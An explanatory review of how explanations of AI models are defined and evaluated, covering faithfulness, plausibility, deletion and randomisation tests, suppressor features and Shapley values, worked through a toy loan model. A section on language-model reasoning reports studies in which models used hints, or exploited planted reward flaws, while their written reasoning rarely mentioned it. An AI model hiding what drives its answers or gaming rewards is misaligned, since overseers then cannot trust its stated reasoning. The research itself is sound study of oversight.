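# What makes an explanation of an AI model good: formal definitions of interpretability and of alignment with human concepts

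## Explanations and the requirements placed on them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine-learning research that tries to tell people why a trained system produced a particular output. The need is greatest with neural networks, because their behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons. Researchers have developed many methods of explanation, including heatmaps over an image, a score for each input, short rules, typical examples and sentences in plain English.

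A method for explaining a model can produce bad explanations, and a bad explanation can be worse than none. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points to two dangers. People tend to trust a prediction more when an explanation comes with it, often without examining the explanation. Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output from the same model. It is therefore necessary to define a good explanation, which computer scientists have been trying to do since the days of hand-written expert systems, first by listing desirable properties and later by stating conditions precise enough to prove or test.

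### A loan model

A very small model helps in telling the properties apart. Suppose a bank's model takes three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: whether income is high, whether the applicant is free of debt, and whether there is a guarantor, meaning someone who promises to repay if the applicant fails to. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model computes

f(income, no debt, guarantor) = income AND (no debt OR guarantor)

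and approves the loan when the result is 1. The three facts are independent and each is true half the time, so all eight combinations are equally common. Three of them lead to approval, namely (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), which makes the approval rate 3/8.

An applicant with high income, no debt and no guarantor has the input (1,1,0). The model approves, and the applicant wants to know why. "Because your income is high" is short and easy to believe, but the model turns down a quarter of high-income applicants, those with a debt and no guarantor. "Because your income is high and you have no debt" is better because, given those two facts, the model would approve with or without a guarantor. The full formula covers every possible applicant, but it is longer. An auditor checking the bank's policy would want the formula, though the applicant probably would not.

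### Model, explanation and context

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) built this dependence on the listener into their definition of an explanation in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*. In XAI, the model is the trained system whose outputs need explaining, usually written f, with f(x) as its output on an input x. They define an explanation as a re-expression of the model in another medium that people can share. It has a purpose, an audience and a language, which can include charts and formulas as well as words. An explanation is good if it is accurate, the audience can understand its language, and it helps to achieve its purpose. They condensed the core of this definition in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), where explaining a model M means representing it in some language L for an audience A and a purpose P.

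Their standard example is a regression model, a formula that adds up weighted inputs. A clinician with statistical training may find the formula behind a heart-disease risk score a good explanation. A patient who wants to know what to change in his life will not, though he may follow the colour-coded risk charts in New Zealand's primary care handbook, which serve the same purpose. A regression with 10,000 interacting terms would be too complex for the clinician as well. "Accurate" here means accurate to the model. If the loan model approves people who later default, an accurate explanation will describe a bad rule, and the bank may learn from it that the rule is bad.

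Other definitions also make explanation relative to an audience, but they differ on whether an explanation must be true. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, a framework for medical AI, a system is explainable to the extent that an explainer can give an audience the information it needs to draw the inferences its purposes call for. Whether one system is more explainable than another is not well defined until the audience and purpose are specified. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four definitions from software engineering and merged them into one, in which an explanation is information that contributes to a person's understanding of something, in a context and with a goal. This wording does not plainly rule out a comforting falsehood that leaves the person feeling informed. Leue and colleagues propose adding correctness to the definition, a requirement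 that Merry and colleagues included from the start.

Formal definitions are possible even if the quality of an explanation depends on its audience. This dependence rules out a single score that ranks all explanations for everybody. But once the audience and purpose are fixed, we can state exactly what an explanation must satisfy, and many conditions, such as being true of the model, do not vary much with the audience.

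### Explained afterwards, or readable from the start

A researcher can train whatever model predicts best and then explain it with a separate method, which the literature calls post-hoc explanation, or build a model that people can read directly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses f for the model and e for the explanation method. The method can explain the prediction for a single input x, written e(f(x)), or the whole model, written e(f). In a readable model, the explanation method and the model are the same, so e = f.

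The loan formula belongs to a readable class of models. If the bank had instead trained a neural network that computed the same function, it would need a post-hoc method, and someone would have to check the explanation against the network. The formula needs no such check because it is its own explanation (e = f). But the 10,000-term regression shows that belonging to a supposedly readable class does not guarantee that people can read the model. Merry and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish an *explainable* model, which allows for an explanation, from an *explained* one, for which somebody has produced and verified an explanation.

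Some writers reserve "interpretable" for readable models and "explainable" for post-hoc methods, while Nauta and colleagues treat the words as synonyms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still found three incompatible positions: that interpretability is a precondition of explainability, that explainability implies interpretability, and that the two words are synonyms. The choice of terms matters little as long as a writer distinguishes readable models from post-hoc methods.

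### From lists to conditions

*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists nine requirements for the part of an expert system that explains its advice. The expert systems it discusses were programs that reasoned from knowledge people had written down by hand. The first requirement is fidelity, which means that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. Moore and Paris cite earlier papers by William Swartout for this requirement. To meet it, they say, the program should generate its explanations directly from the knowledge it uses to solve problems, because text that a programmer writes in advance goes out of date as the program changes. Most of the other eight requirements concern conversation, such as answering follow-up questions and allowing for what the user already knows. A few, such as portability to new subject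 areas, are engineering conveniences.

Learned models contain no written rules for an explanation to restate. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, notes that early explanations were fairly direct restatements of hand-coded rules and that newer systems may have a harder time producing even those. Fidelity used to depend on good programming, but with learned models researchers had to define and measure it.

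In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a person "in understandable terms". Merry and colleagues object, fairly, that this leaves both "explain" and "understandable" undefined. Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification of evaluations has lasted better. It covers trials with experts on a real task, simpler experiments with lay people, and computed measures, such as the explanation's size, that involve no people. They thought computed measures were best suited to kinds of model that user studies had already shown to be interpretable. Dembinsky and colleagues cite them and Zachary Lipton for the warning that people who judge explanations, especially developers, are prone to confirmation bias. Drawing on the social sciences, Tim Miller added that an explanation should account for why one event happened instead of another. An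 explanation of a loan decision, for example, would cover why the bank approved the loan instead of refusing it.

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divided the requirements for an explanation into interpretability and fidelity. Interpretability consists of clarity (a single rationale, similar for similar cases) and parsimony. Fidelity consists of soundness (truth to the model) and completeness (enough information to compute the output).

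Nauta and colleagues drew up the longest of the well-known lists, the twelve "Co-12" properties, and used it to sort how 361 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 evaluated explanations. Six properties concern content:

- correctness, or truth to the model;
- completeness, or how much of the model's behaviour the explanation describes;
- consistency, so that identical inputs get identical explanations;
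- continuity, so that similar inputs get similar ones;
- contrastivity, which is Miller's point;
- covariate complexity, or whether the explanation uses features that people understand.

Compactness (size), composition (format) and confidence (whether the explanation comes with a probability) concern presentation. The remaining three concern the user: context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what the user already believes) and controllability (whether the user can influence the explanation).

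Some of these requirements are easy to state mathematically, but doing so usually reveals a disagreement. For methods that observe only inputs and outputs, one version of consistency requires that if two models f and g give the same output on every input, then e(f) = e(g). The loan formula and the neural network that imitates it must then receive the same explanation. That is right if an explanation is about which applicants get loans, but less obviously right if it is about how the model reaches its decision, because the network may reach it differently. Nauta and colleagues find both views in the literature. Some authors want the condition even for methods that look inside the model, while others want matching explanations for separately trained copies of a model only when the copies follow the same reasoning path.

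There is still no agreed list of the properties an explanation should have. Dembinsky and colleagues compare about thirty reviews, one of which uses only faithfulness while others use all twelve Co-12 properties. They propose seven properties of their own: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They then sort 41 groups of metrics under these seven.

A flat list also hides that some properties are worth little without others. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) arranges the desiderata as a directed graph, with an arrow from each property to the ones that presuppose it. Faithfulness and robustness come near the start, and trust and accountability come later. The idea is sound, since an auditor who relies on an unfaithful explanation has not audited the model. Individual arrows are more debatable. The graph for human oversight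 makes the robustness of the AI system depend on the robustness of its explanations, but a model can be robust without being explained. The arrow makes sense only as a claim about what an overseer needs to secure that robustness. The graphs are based on the authors' reading and judgment, as they acknowledge, and no large-scale empirical study has tested them.

### What each property relates

Every property on these lists relates an explanation to the model, to a person, or to both. Sorting them this way prevents the common mistake of treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. Plausibility is an explanation's power to convince a person, and faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation is true of the model. If an explanation looks absurd, either the method has misdescribed a sensible model or it has correctly described an absurd one, and as Nauta and colleagues point out, we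 cannot tell which by looking at the explanation. An explanation that looks reasonable is ambiguous in the same way.

| Property | Relates the explanation to | Nearest Co-12 property | Question about the loan explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | the model | correctness | Did being free of debt really matter to this approval? |
| Coverage | the model | completeness | Does it also account for applicants with a guarantor? |
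| Simplicity | a person | compactness | Can the applicant hold it in mind? |
| Plausibility | a person | coherence | Does it strike a loan officer as reasonable? |
| Simulatability | both | none | Can the applicant now predict the model's other decisions? |
| Alignment | both | covariate complexity | Does "no debt" mean to the model what it means to the applicant? |

Researchers sometimes classify similar requirements differently. Markus and colleagues count similar rationales for similar cases as part of what makes an explanation understandable, whereas Nauta and colleagues place nearly the same requirement under content. "Coverage" is a safer word than "completeness" for how much of the model's relevant behaviour an explanation accounts for, because in work on importance scores "completeness" means that the scores add up to a particular total.

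In discussions of AI risk, "alignment" usually refers to whether an AI system shares human values or goals. In work on explanations, it refers more narrowly to whether a concept inside the model means what its human name means. Suppose a bank's loan model uses a concept called "no debt", but the bank's database records only debts owed to that bank. An applicant with large loans elsewhere is told that the model approved her because she has no debt. The explanation is simple and faithful to the model's calculation, but it misinforms her because "no debt" in the model means only "no debt with this bank". Neither inspecting the arithmetic alone nor asking her whether she understood would expose the error.

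### What researchers define and test

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of this reaches everyday research. They collected papers from the field's main conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for 2023 and 2024 (their results table also includes ICLR 2025). They used a keyword search of abstracts and then a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out 617 papers on explainability. They then had the same model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each paper, without judging whether those claims are correct.

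By this count, 77% of the papers propose a new method. Only 11% contain a formal definition of interpretability or explainability, although about 20% are presented as theory. About 56% report experiments on faithfulness, and 11% include a study with human users.

The large contrasts are believable, but the small percentages are less certain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). A sample that small is compatible with true agreement anywhere from roughly 70% to 97%, and it allows little more than one check per question. The 12% error rate is also as large as the 11% figures themselves. The wording matters too, because a paper could define exactly what its importance scores compute and still get a "no" for not defining explainability. However, the share of papers with formal definitions stayed between 7% and 16% at every conference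 in the main survey, and it was even lower at two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language. User studies were somewhat more common at those two, at about 19%, and the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

The second half of the evidence is a questionnaire with 43 respondents. The main results exclude nine who used only readable models. The other 34 are researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, and about 70% of them are academics.

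Importance scores were the most widely used, with 24 users spread over 16 techniques. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). To judge correctness, 44% compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility at least as much as faithfulness, and 35% used a quantitative metric. Nearly a quarter did not check at all. When asked about difficulties, 44% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Yet about three quarters said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

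They conclude that the field should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. Deep learning did very well by building first and theorising later, but they argue that it had a clear signal of progress, better predictions, which XAI lacks. That seems right, though it makes a stronger case for agreed tests than for agreed definitions. Even faithfulness, the property that researchers test most, lacks an agreed test. For heatmaps alone, researchers use tests that scramble the model, disturb the input or retrain the model, and a method can pass one and fail another.

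## Faithfulness to the model

### Why a convincing explanation can be false

People judge an explanation by comparing it with reasons they would find good, but a model may reach its output in another way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore want researchers to test faithfulness separately from plausibility. One of their examples is a program that learns from human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. This training makes its text resemble a human explanation, but nothing ties the text to the other model's calculation. Suppose a judge reads such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes the text for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to look further.

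An explanation can help people with their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore say a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They also rule out comparison with "correct" explanations supplied by people, because when a model gives a wrong answer, a faithful explanation would show how it reached that answer.

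They are equally wary of models described as readable from the start. Many researchers treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word of its input, as a built-in explanation until several papers cast doubt on this. The objection does not apply to the loan formula from the previous section, because that formula is the model's entire calculation, while attention weights are only one part of a much larger calculation.

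Researchers had usually treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter and looked for counterexamples. For instance, a method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that always produce the same outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect nearly every method to fail such tests, because an explanation is normally simpler than the model, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of the inputs. This is sensible. In the loan model, "because your income is high" is wrong for a quarter of high-income applicants, so a yes-or-no test would reject it just as it would reject "because you applied on a Tuesday".

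However, an explanation can leave out information without being false. "The model never approves anyone without a high income" is exactly true of the loan model, although it omits most of the model. Coverage and faithfulness therefore need separate measures. A short explanation is still usually not enough to determine every output.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turned the idea of degree into two measures. They treat the explanation e(x) of an output f(x) as a property of the input. A classifier that labels a photograph "savannah", for example, might come with the explanation "contains a zebra". The measures are probabilities over another input x′, drawn from the inputs that occur in practice:

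- consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ has the same explanation as x )
- sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x is true of x′ )

A second photograph might contain both a zebra and a baobab tree and have the explanation "contains a baobab tree". It is included when measuring the sufficiency of "contains a zebra", because it contains one, but not when measuring the consistency, because its explanation is different. Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a score for the whole explanation method.

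For the approved loan applicant (1,1,0), four possible explanations have these sufficiency scores:

| Explanation | Inputs that satisfy it | Approved among them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| High income | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| High income and no debt | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| High income, no debt and no guarantor | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Consistency depends on which explanations the method gives to other applicants. Suppose it gives all three kinds of approved applicant the explanation "your income is high" and gives the refused high-income applicant the explanation "you have a debt and no guarantor". Then "your income is high" has a consistency of 1, because only approved applicants receive it, but its sufficiency is still 0.75.

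Consistency is the weaker requirement. A method that gave every approved applicant the explanation "A" and every refused applicant the explanation "B" would be perfectly consistent but explain nothing. Dasgupta and colleagues show that average consistency equals the accuracy of one way of guessing the output from the explanation alone, so it measures whether the explanation contains the output. They also prove that SHAP, a popular method for computing importance scores, is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the output minus a constant. Any other set of numbers with the same total would also be perfectly consistent. They do not give a sufficiency result for importance scores, since it is unclear when one applicant's scores "apply" to another applicant.

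Sufficiency also has a limitation, because it measures which outputs accompany a property, and a property can accompany approval without the model using it. Suppose the loan form also records whether the applicant is a private-banking client, which the model ignores, and every such client has a high income and no debt. The explanation "Because you are a private-banking client" then has a sufficiency of 1, although changing that entry would never change a decision.

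Both measures also depend on the population. If 80% of applicants had debts and half had guarantors, independently of each other, the model would approve only 60% of high-income applicants, and the score of "your income is high" would fall from 0.75 to 0.6 even though the model had not changed. Dasgupta and colleagues split American census records into two populations. Anchors, a method that gives rules as explanations, had the highest consistency on one population (0.93), while a rounded version of SHAP had the highest on the other (0.89). A faithfulness score from the developer's test data may therefore not hold for a bank with different customers.

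Estimating either measure from a sample also requires several inputs to which the same explanation applies. Dasgupta and colleagues tested ways of explaining a film-review classifier by highlighting words. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.71 on sufficiency, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.48. Highlighting every word scored 0, even though its sufficiency is 1 by definition, because no two reviews in the sample shared an explanation and the estimator had nothing to compare. The number of examples a tester needs grows with the number of different explanations, and when every input gets a unique one, no finite sample can distinguish a faithful method from an unfaithful one.

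### Deleting, retraining and randomising

Most heatmaps assign each pixel an importance score, and researchers have built separate tests for them. In the most common, called deletion, the tester replaces pixels step by step, starting with the highest-scoring, and records how fast the model's output for the original class falls. A faster fall, and so a smaller area under the curve of that output, counts as greater faithfulness. Insertion instead starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first.

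Deletion measures how much the output changes when the pixels that the method ranks highly are replaced, so the result depends on what replaces them. Consider a model that computes x₁ + 3x₂ for the input (6, 1). Replacing a value with zero lowers the output by 6 for x₁ and by 3 for x₂, so x₁ should rank first. Adding the same random amount to either value changes the output three times as much for x₂, so x₂ should rank first. The rankings differ even though the model's formula is fully known. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear models in general, the best methods multiply each weight by the input value when the replacement is zero and use the weights alone when noise is added.

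For an image network, Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement used. The insertion ranking was steadier, but because of a flaw in the metric. About 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from anything in the training data, so the score is higher for methods that restore a normal-looking image sooner. They wanted a replacement that removes information but still leaves a natural image, and none of the existing ones they tested did both.

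Deletion can still be informative with a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared heatmaps with a random ordering of the pixels. On one convolutional network, maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, scored 0.486 against 0.498 for random order (lower is better). On another, they scored worse than random, 0.544 against 0.508. Rollout, a different method, scored 0.221 against 0.480 for random order. The paper concludes that the Grad-CAM maps carried almost no information about the predictions. That may be too strong, because random deletion speckles the entire image while a Grad-CAM map removes connected patches, and speckle may disrupt a network's predictions for reasons unrelated to which pixels are important. Still, the test provides no evidence that those Grad-CAM maps are faithful.

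Redundancy causes a different error. For the loan applicant (1,1,1), deleting either "no debt" or the guarantor alone doesn't change the decision, because the other is enough. One-at-a-time deletion would therefore suggest that neither fact matters, even though deleting both leads to a refusal.

Retraining deals with the problem of unnatural images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. When they replaced 90% of the pixels at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. So most of the drop came from the strangeness of the images, and the remaining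 pixels still contained much of the information. By this test, the basic gradient methods they tried ranked pixels no better than chance, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better.

But retraining means that the test measures a different model from the one being explained. If a bank's records contain both gross and net income, and the model uses only gross income, a retrained model can switch to net income with hardly any loss of accuracy. The test would then rate gross income as unimportant even though the original model depended on it completely. Retraining measures whether the remaining data can replace the deleted features, which is a fact about the data. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR is also biased towards blurry heatmaps. Because of this bias, altering heatmaps without using the model or the data often improved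 their ROAR scores, even though such changes could not add information about the model.

Randomisation tests change the model while keeping the image fixed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a method describes what the network has learned, its heatmap should change when the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, hardly changed. They looked convincing because they outlined the objects in the picture, much as an edge detector does without any trained model.

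Yet Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on a form of deletion that replaces image regions with blurred copies. They attributed the conflict between this result and the randomisation test to the test itself. The usual measure of similarity between two maps is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated, so a method that produced pure noise would score almost perfectly. Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no change above them can make the output depend on the grass, and a faithful map should mark it as unimportant before and after randomisation. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), both guided backpropagation and plain backpropagation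 passed on specially built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

These tests can disagree even when each is computed correctly, because they measure dependence on different things: the pixels of one image, the information in a dataset, and the learned weights. Deletion comes closest to faithfulness as defined here, if the tester tries several replacements for the deleted pixels and includes a random control. Randomisation works best as a screen, because a map that stays the same when the whole network is random cannot describe what the network learned, while a map that changes may still be noise.

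### What the explanation should be correct about

All of these tests assume that an explanation should be correct about the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that this is not enough for what people do with explanations. Their main evidence is a kind of feature called a suppressor, and the version of the example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) is the easiest to follow. Let y be the quantity to predict and d a disturbance that is independent of it. One sensor records both together and another records only the disturbance:

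x₁ = y + d  x₂ = d

The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. If y is 5 and d is 3, the sensors read 8 and 3, and the model outputs 5. The weight on x₂ is −1, equal in magnitude to the weight on x₁, although x₂ is independent of y and so can't help predict it on its own.

Suppressors are common outside such examples. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease, which is false. Similarly, a hiring model with a weight on sex might be using it to remove a sex-related distortion from another feature, so we can't tell from the weight alone whether the model is discriminating or correcting for that distortion.

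They propose that importance scores should have the *statistical association property*, meaning that a feature gets a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Many popular methods lack this property, including gradients, LIME and SHAP. Deletion does not expose the problem. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 5 to 8 and makes the predictions worse, so a method that gives x₂ a high score looks faithful.

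An older method called Pattern has the property in this example. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. The output equals y, so the score of x₁ is the variance of y and the score of x₂ is zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extend Pattern to non-linear models by applying it to a linear approximation of the model around each input. They compute each feature's covariance with the approximation's output, because using the true answer would explain the task instead of the model.

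One objection is that x₂ does matter to the model, because changing its entry from 3 to 4 lowers the output from 5 to 4. Haufe and colleagues answer that a change in the disturbance itself has no effect, because both sensors would rise by one and the model would still output 5. Both statements are true, since the objection is about changing an entry in the model's input and the answer is about changing the world that produces the input.

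In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of Shapley values, which are importance scores borrowed from game theory, and argued that the right choice between them depends on the use. The "interventional" version breaks the links between features and gives no importance to a feature that the model does not use. The "observational" version keeps the links, so an unused feature can get credit for being correlated with a used one. In a model of mortality that did not include body mass index, the observational version still gave it some importance.

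Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version for a person refused a loan. They trained a model of default risk on real loans and let each applicant set up to ten features to their average values, in order of importance. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, since for a linear model the interventional score is exactly how much the output changes when a feature is set to its average. Their other case is stronger evidence that the better version depends on the purpose. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking found more of the 40. A biologist looking for genes to study cares little about which of several correlated genes a particular model used.

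But being "true to the data" can mean two things, because a feature may be uninformative alone and informative in combination with others. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two independent coin flips and a target that is 1 when exactly one of them is heads. Neither flip is associated with the target, yet together they determine it. The paper concludes that no single score can show both a feature's association with the target on its own and its association given the other features.

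This is a serious difficulty for the statistical association property. It would require a score of zero for both coin flips, though Haufe and colleagues list the discovery of complex genetic interactions among the purposes that the property is supposed to serve. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that association with the target alone is insufficient. They also show why simply taking the other features into account is risky. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test for diabetes, and the reading is

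85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate) + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

with 15% of patients diabetic and a standard deviation of 10 for the noise. Take a reading of 149. If the patient ate 60 grams, the formula predicts 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, and the probability of diabetes is above 99%. If the patient ate 110 grams, the predictions are 129 and 169, the reading lies halfway between them, and the probability stays at 15%. A big breakfast therefore gets a negative importance score, as if it protected against diabetes, when it only offers another explanation for the high reading.

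*cc-Shapley* corrects this by calculating what would happen if someone intervened to set the other features instead of just observing them. Breakfast then gets a score of zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally cannot be determined from data alone.

The two sides of this dispute are answering different questions, one about the model and one about the world. A weight of −1 on x₂ faithfully shows that the model's output depends on x₂, but it misleads a reader who wants to know which features carry information about the target. Haufe and colleagues are right that users often mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second, but they go too far in treating association with the target as necessary for every purpose they discuss. As they note, a developer may want to know which features a model uses in order to drop the rest. A developer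 who dropped x₂ because it is unrelated to y would ruin the predictor.

Some importance scores may answer neither question well. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained image models to find out what drives these scores. They concluded that the scores depend mainly on how visually prominent a feature is, not on how informative it is about the task.

### Explanations that language models write

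Users can ask a language model to explain an answer, and it will respond in ordinary sentences. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a sequence of reasoning steps, before answering. Such text is easier to read than a list of scores, but models learn to write from human text, so the warning about plausible explanations fully applies to it. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model produces its answer with the chain as part of its input, but the answer may still depend on something the chain leaves out.

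Hint tests look for such omissions. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The score is the share of hint-driven switches where the reasoning mentions it. Because answers vary from run to run, the tester must also estimate how many switches would have happened by chance.

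A tester might add a note to a loan application saying that a senior manager favours approval. If the language model's decision changes from refusal to approval but its explanation cites only the applicant's steady income, the explanation omits the cause of the change. The test works because the tester added that cause and so knows part of the right explanation, which is rarely possible with an ordinary output.

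In an early version of the method, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct answer was always "A". Models shifted towards "A" and wrote justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, including a professor's supposed opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

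The same study trained models in settings with a planted flaw that let them earn a high score without doing the task properly. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Reading a model's reasoning therefore may not reveal this kind of misbehaviour.

A low score on a hint test shows that the written reasons are incomplete in a way that matters. Some steps in the chain may still be true, since a model may use a hint and also do the calculation it writes down. A high score covers only the kinds of influence that the tester thought to plant.

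Counterfactual simulatability tests whether a model's explanation of one answer leads to correct predictions of its answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced the method with the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also answer "yes" for penguins. The tester collects related questions, has people or another model predict the answers from the explanation, and compares the predictions with the model's real answers. *Precision* is the share of predictions that are correct, and *generality* is the variety of questions for which the explanation supports a prediction. In the original experiments, more plausible explanations were not more precise.

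This closely resembles sufficiency, except that a reader decides which inputs the explanation covers. A reader told that the loan model approved (1,1,0) because income was high would predict approval for the other three high-income inputs and be right about two of them, for a precision of 2/3. A tester also needs to know how well readers predict without the explanation. Someone who knows how banks usually behave may guess most loan decisions correctly, and the explanation should get credit only for improving on those guesses.

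*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) defines a successful explanation as one that gives a person a coherent picture of the system, meaning a picture that further observations do not contradict. On this view, faithfulness is useful but not necessary. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict what a system will do, but it would not satisfy an auditor who has to establish whether a model used an applicant's ethnicity. If postcode and ethnicity are closely correlated, an explanation that mentions only the postcode could predict nearly every decision correctly even if the model used ethnicity.

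## Importance scores and their axioms

Deletion, retraining and randomisation are experimental tests of importance scores. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave up on such tests because they could think of none that would separate faults in the scores from faults in the model or the strangeness of the altered inputs. Instead, they wrote down axioms, properties that any sensible scores should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

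The two best-known scoring methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, owe much of their standing to theorems proving that only one method can satisfy a certain list of axioms. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, most practitioners used importance scores, although only 18% of research papers studied them.

### Shapley values

The older list of axioms comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered players who earn something together and asked how they should divide it, given what every possible group of them would have earned alone. Write v(S) for the earnings of a group S. To explain a model, we treat the features as players and let v(S) be the model's output when we know only the features in S. Each feature's share of the earnings is its importance score. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) sets out the four axioms:

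- Sum rule: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal scores.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any group gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. Under this rule, a feature's score is the average change in v when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time.

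*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines the proof of uniqueness, which starts with simple games where a group earns 1 if it contains every member of some set T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they must split the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its scores.

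To apply the rule to the loan model, we need to define its output when we know only some facts about an applicant. One option is to average the output over the facts we don't know. For the approved applicant with high income, no debt and no guarantor, this gives 3/8 when we know nothing, 3/4 when we know only her income, and 1 when we also know she has no debt. Learning the facts in the order income, debt, guarantor therefore adds 3/8, 1/4 and 0. If we learn first that she has no guarantor, the output falls from 3/8 to 1/4, because applicants without a guarantor are approved less often. Averaging each fact's contribution over all six orders gives 5/12 for high income, 7/24 for no debt and −1/12 for no guarantor. These add up to 5/8, which is her output of 1 minus the overall approval rate of 3/8.

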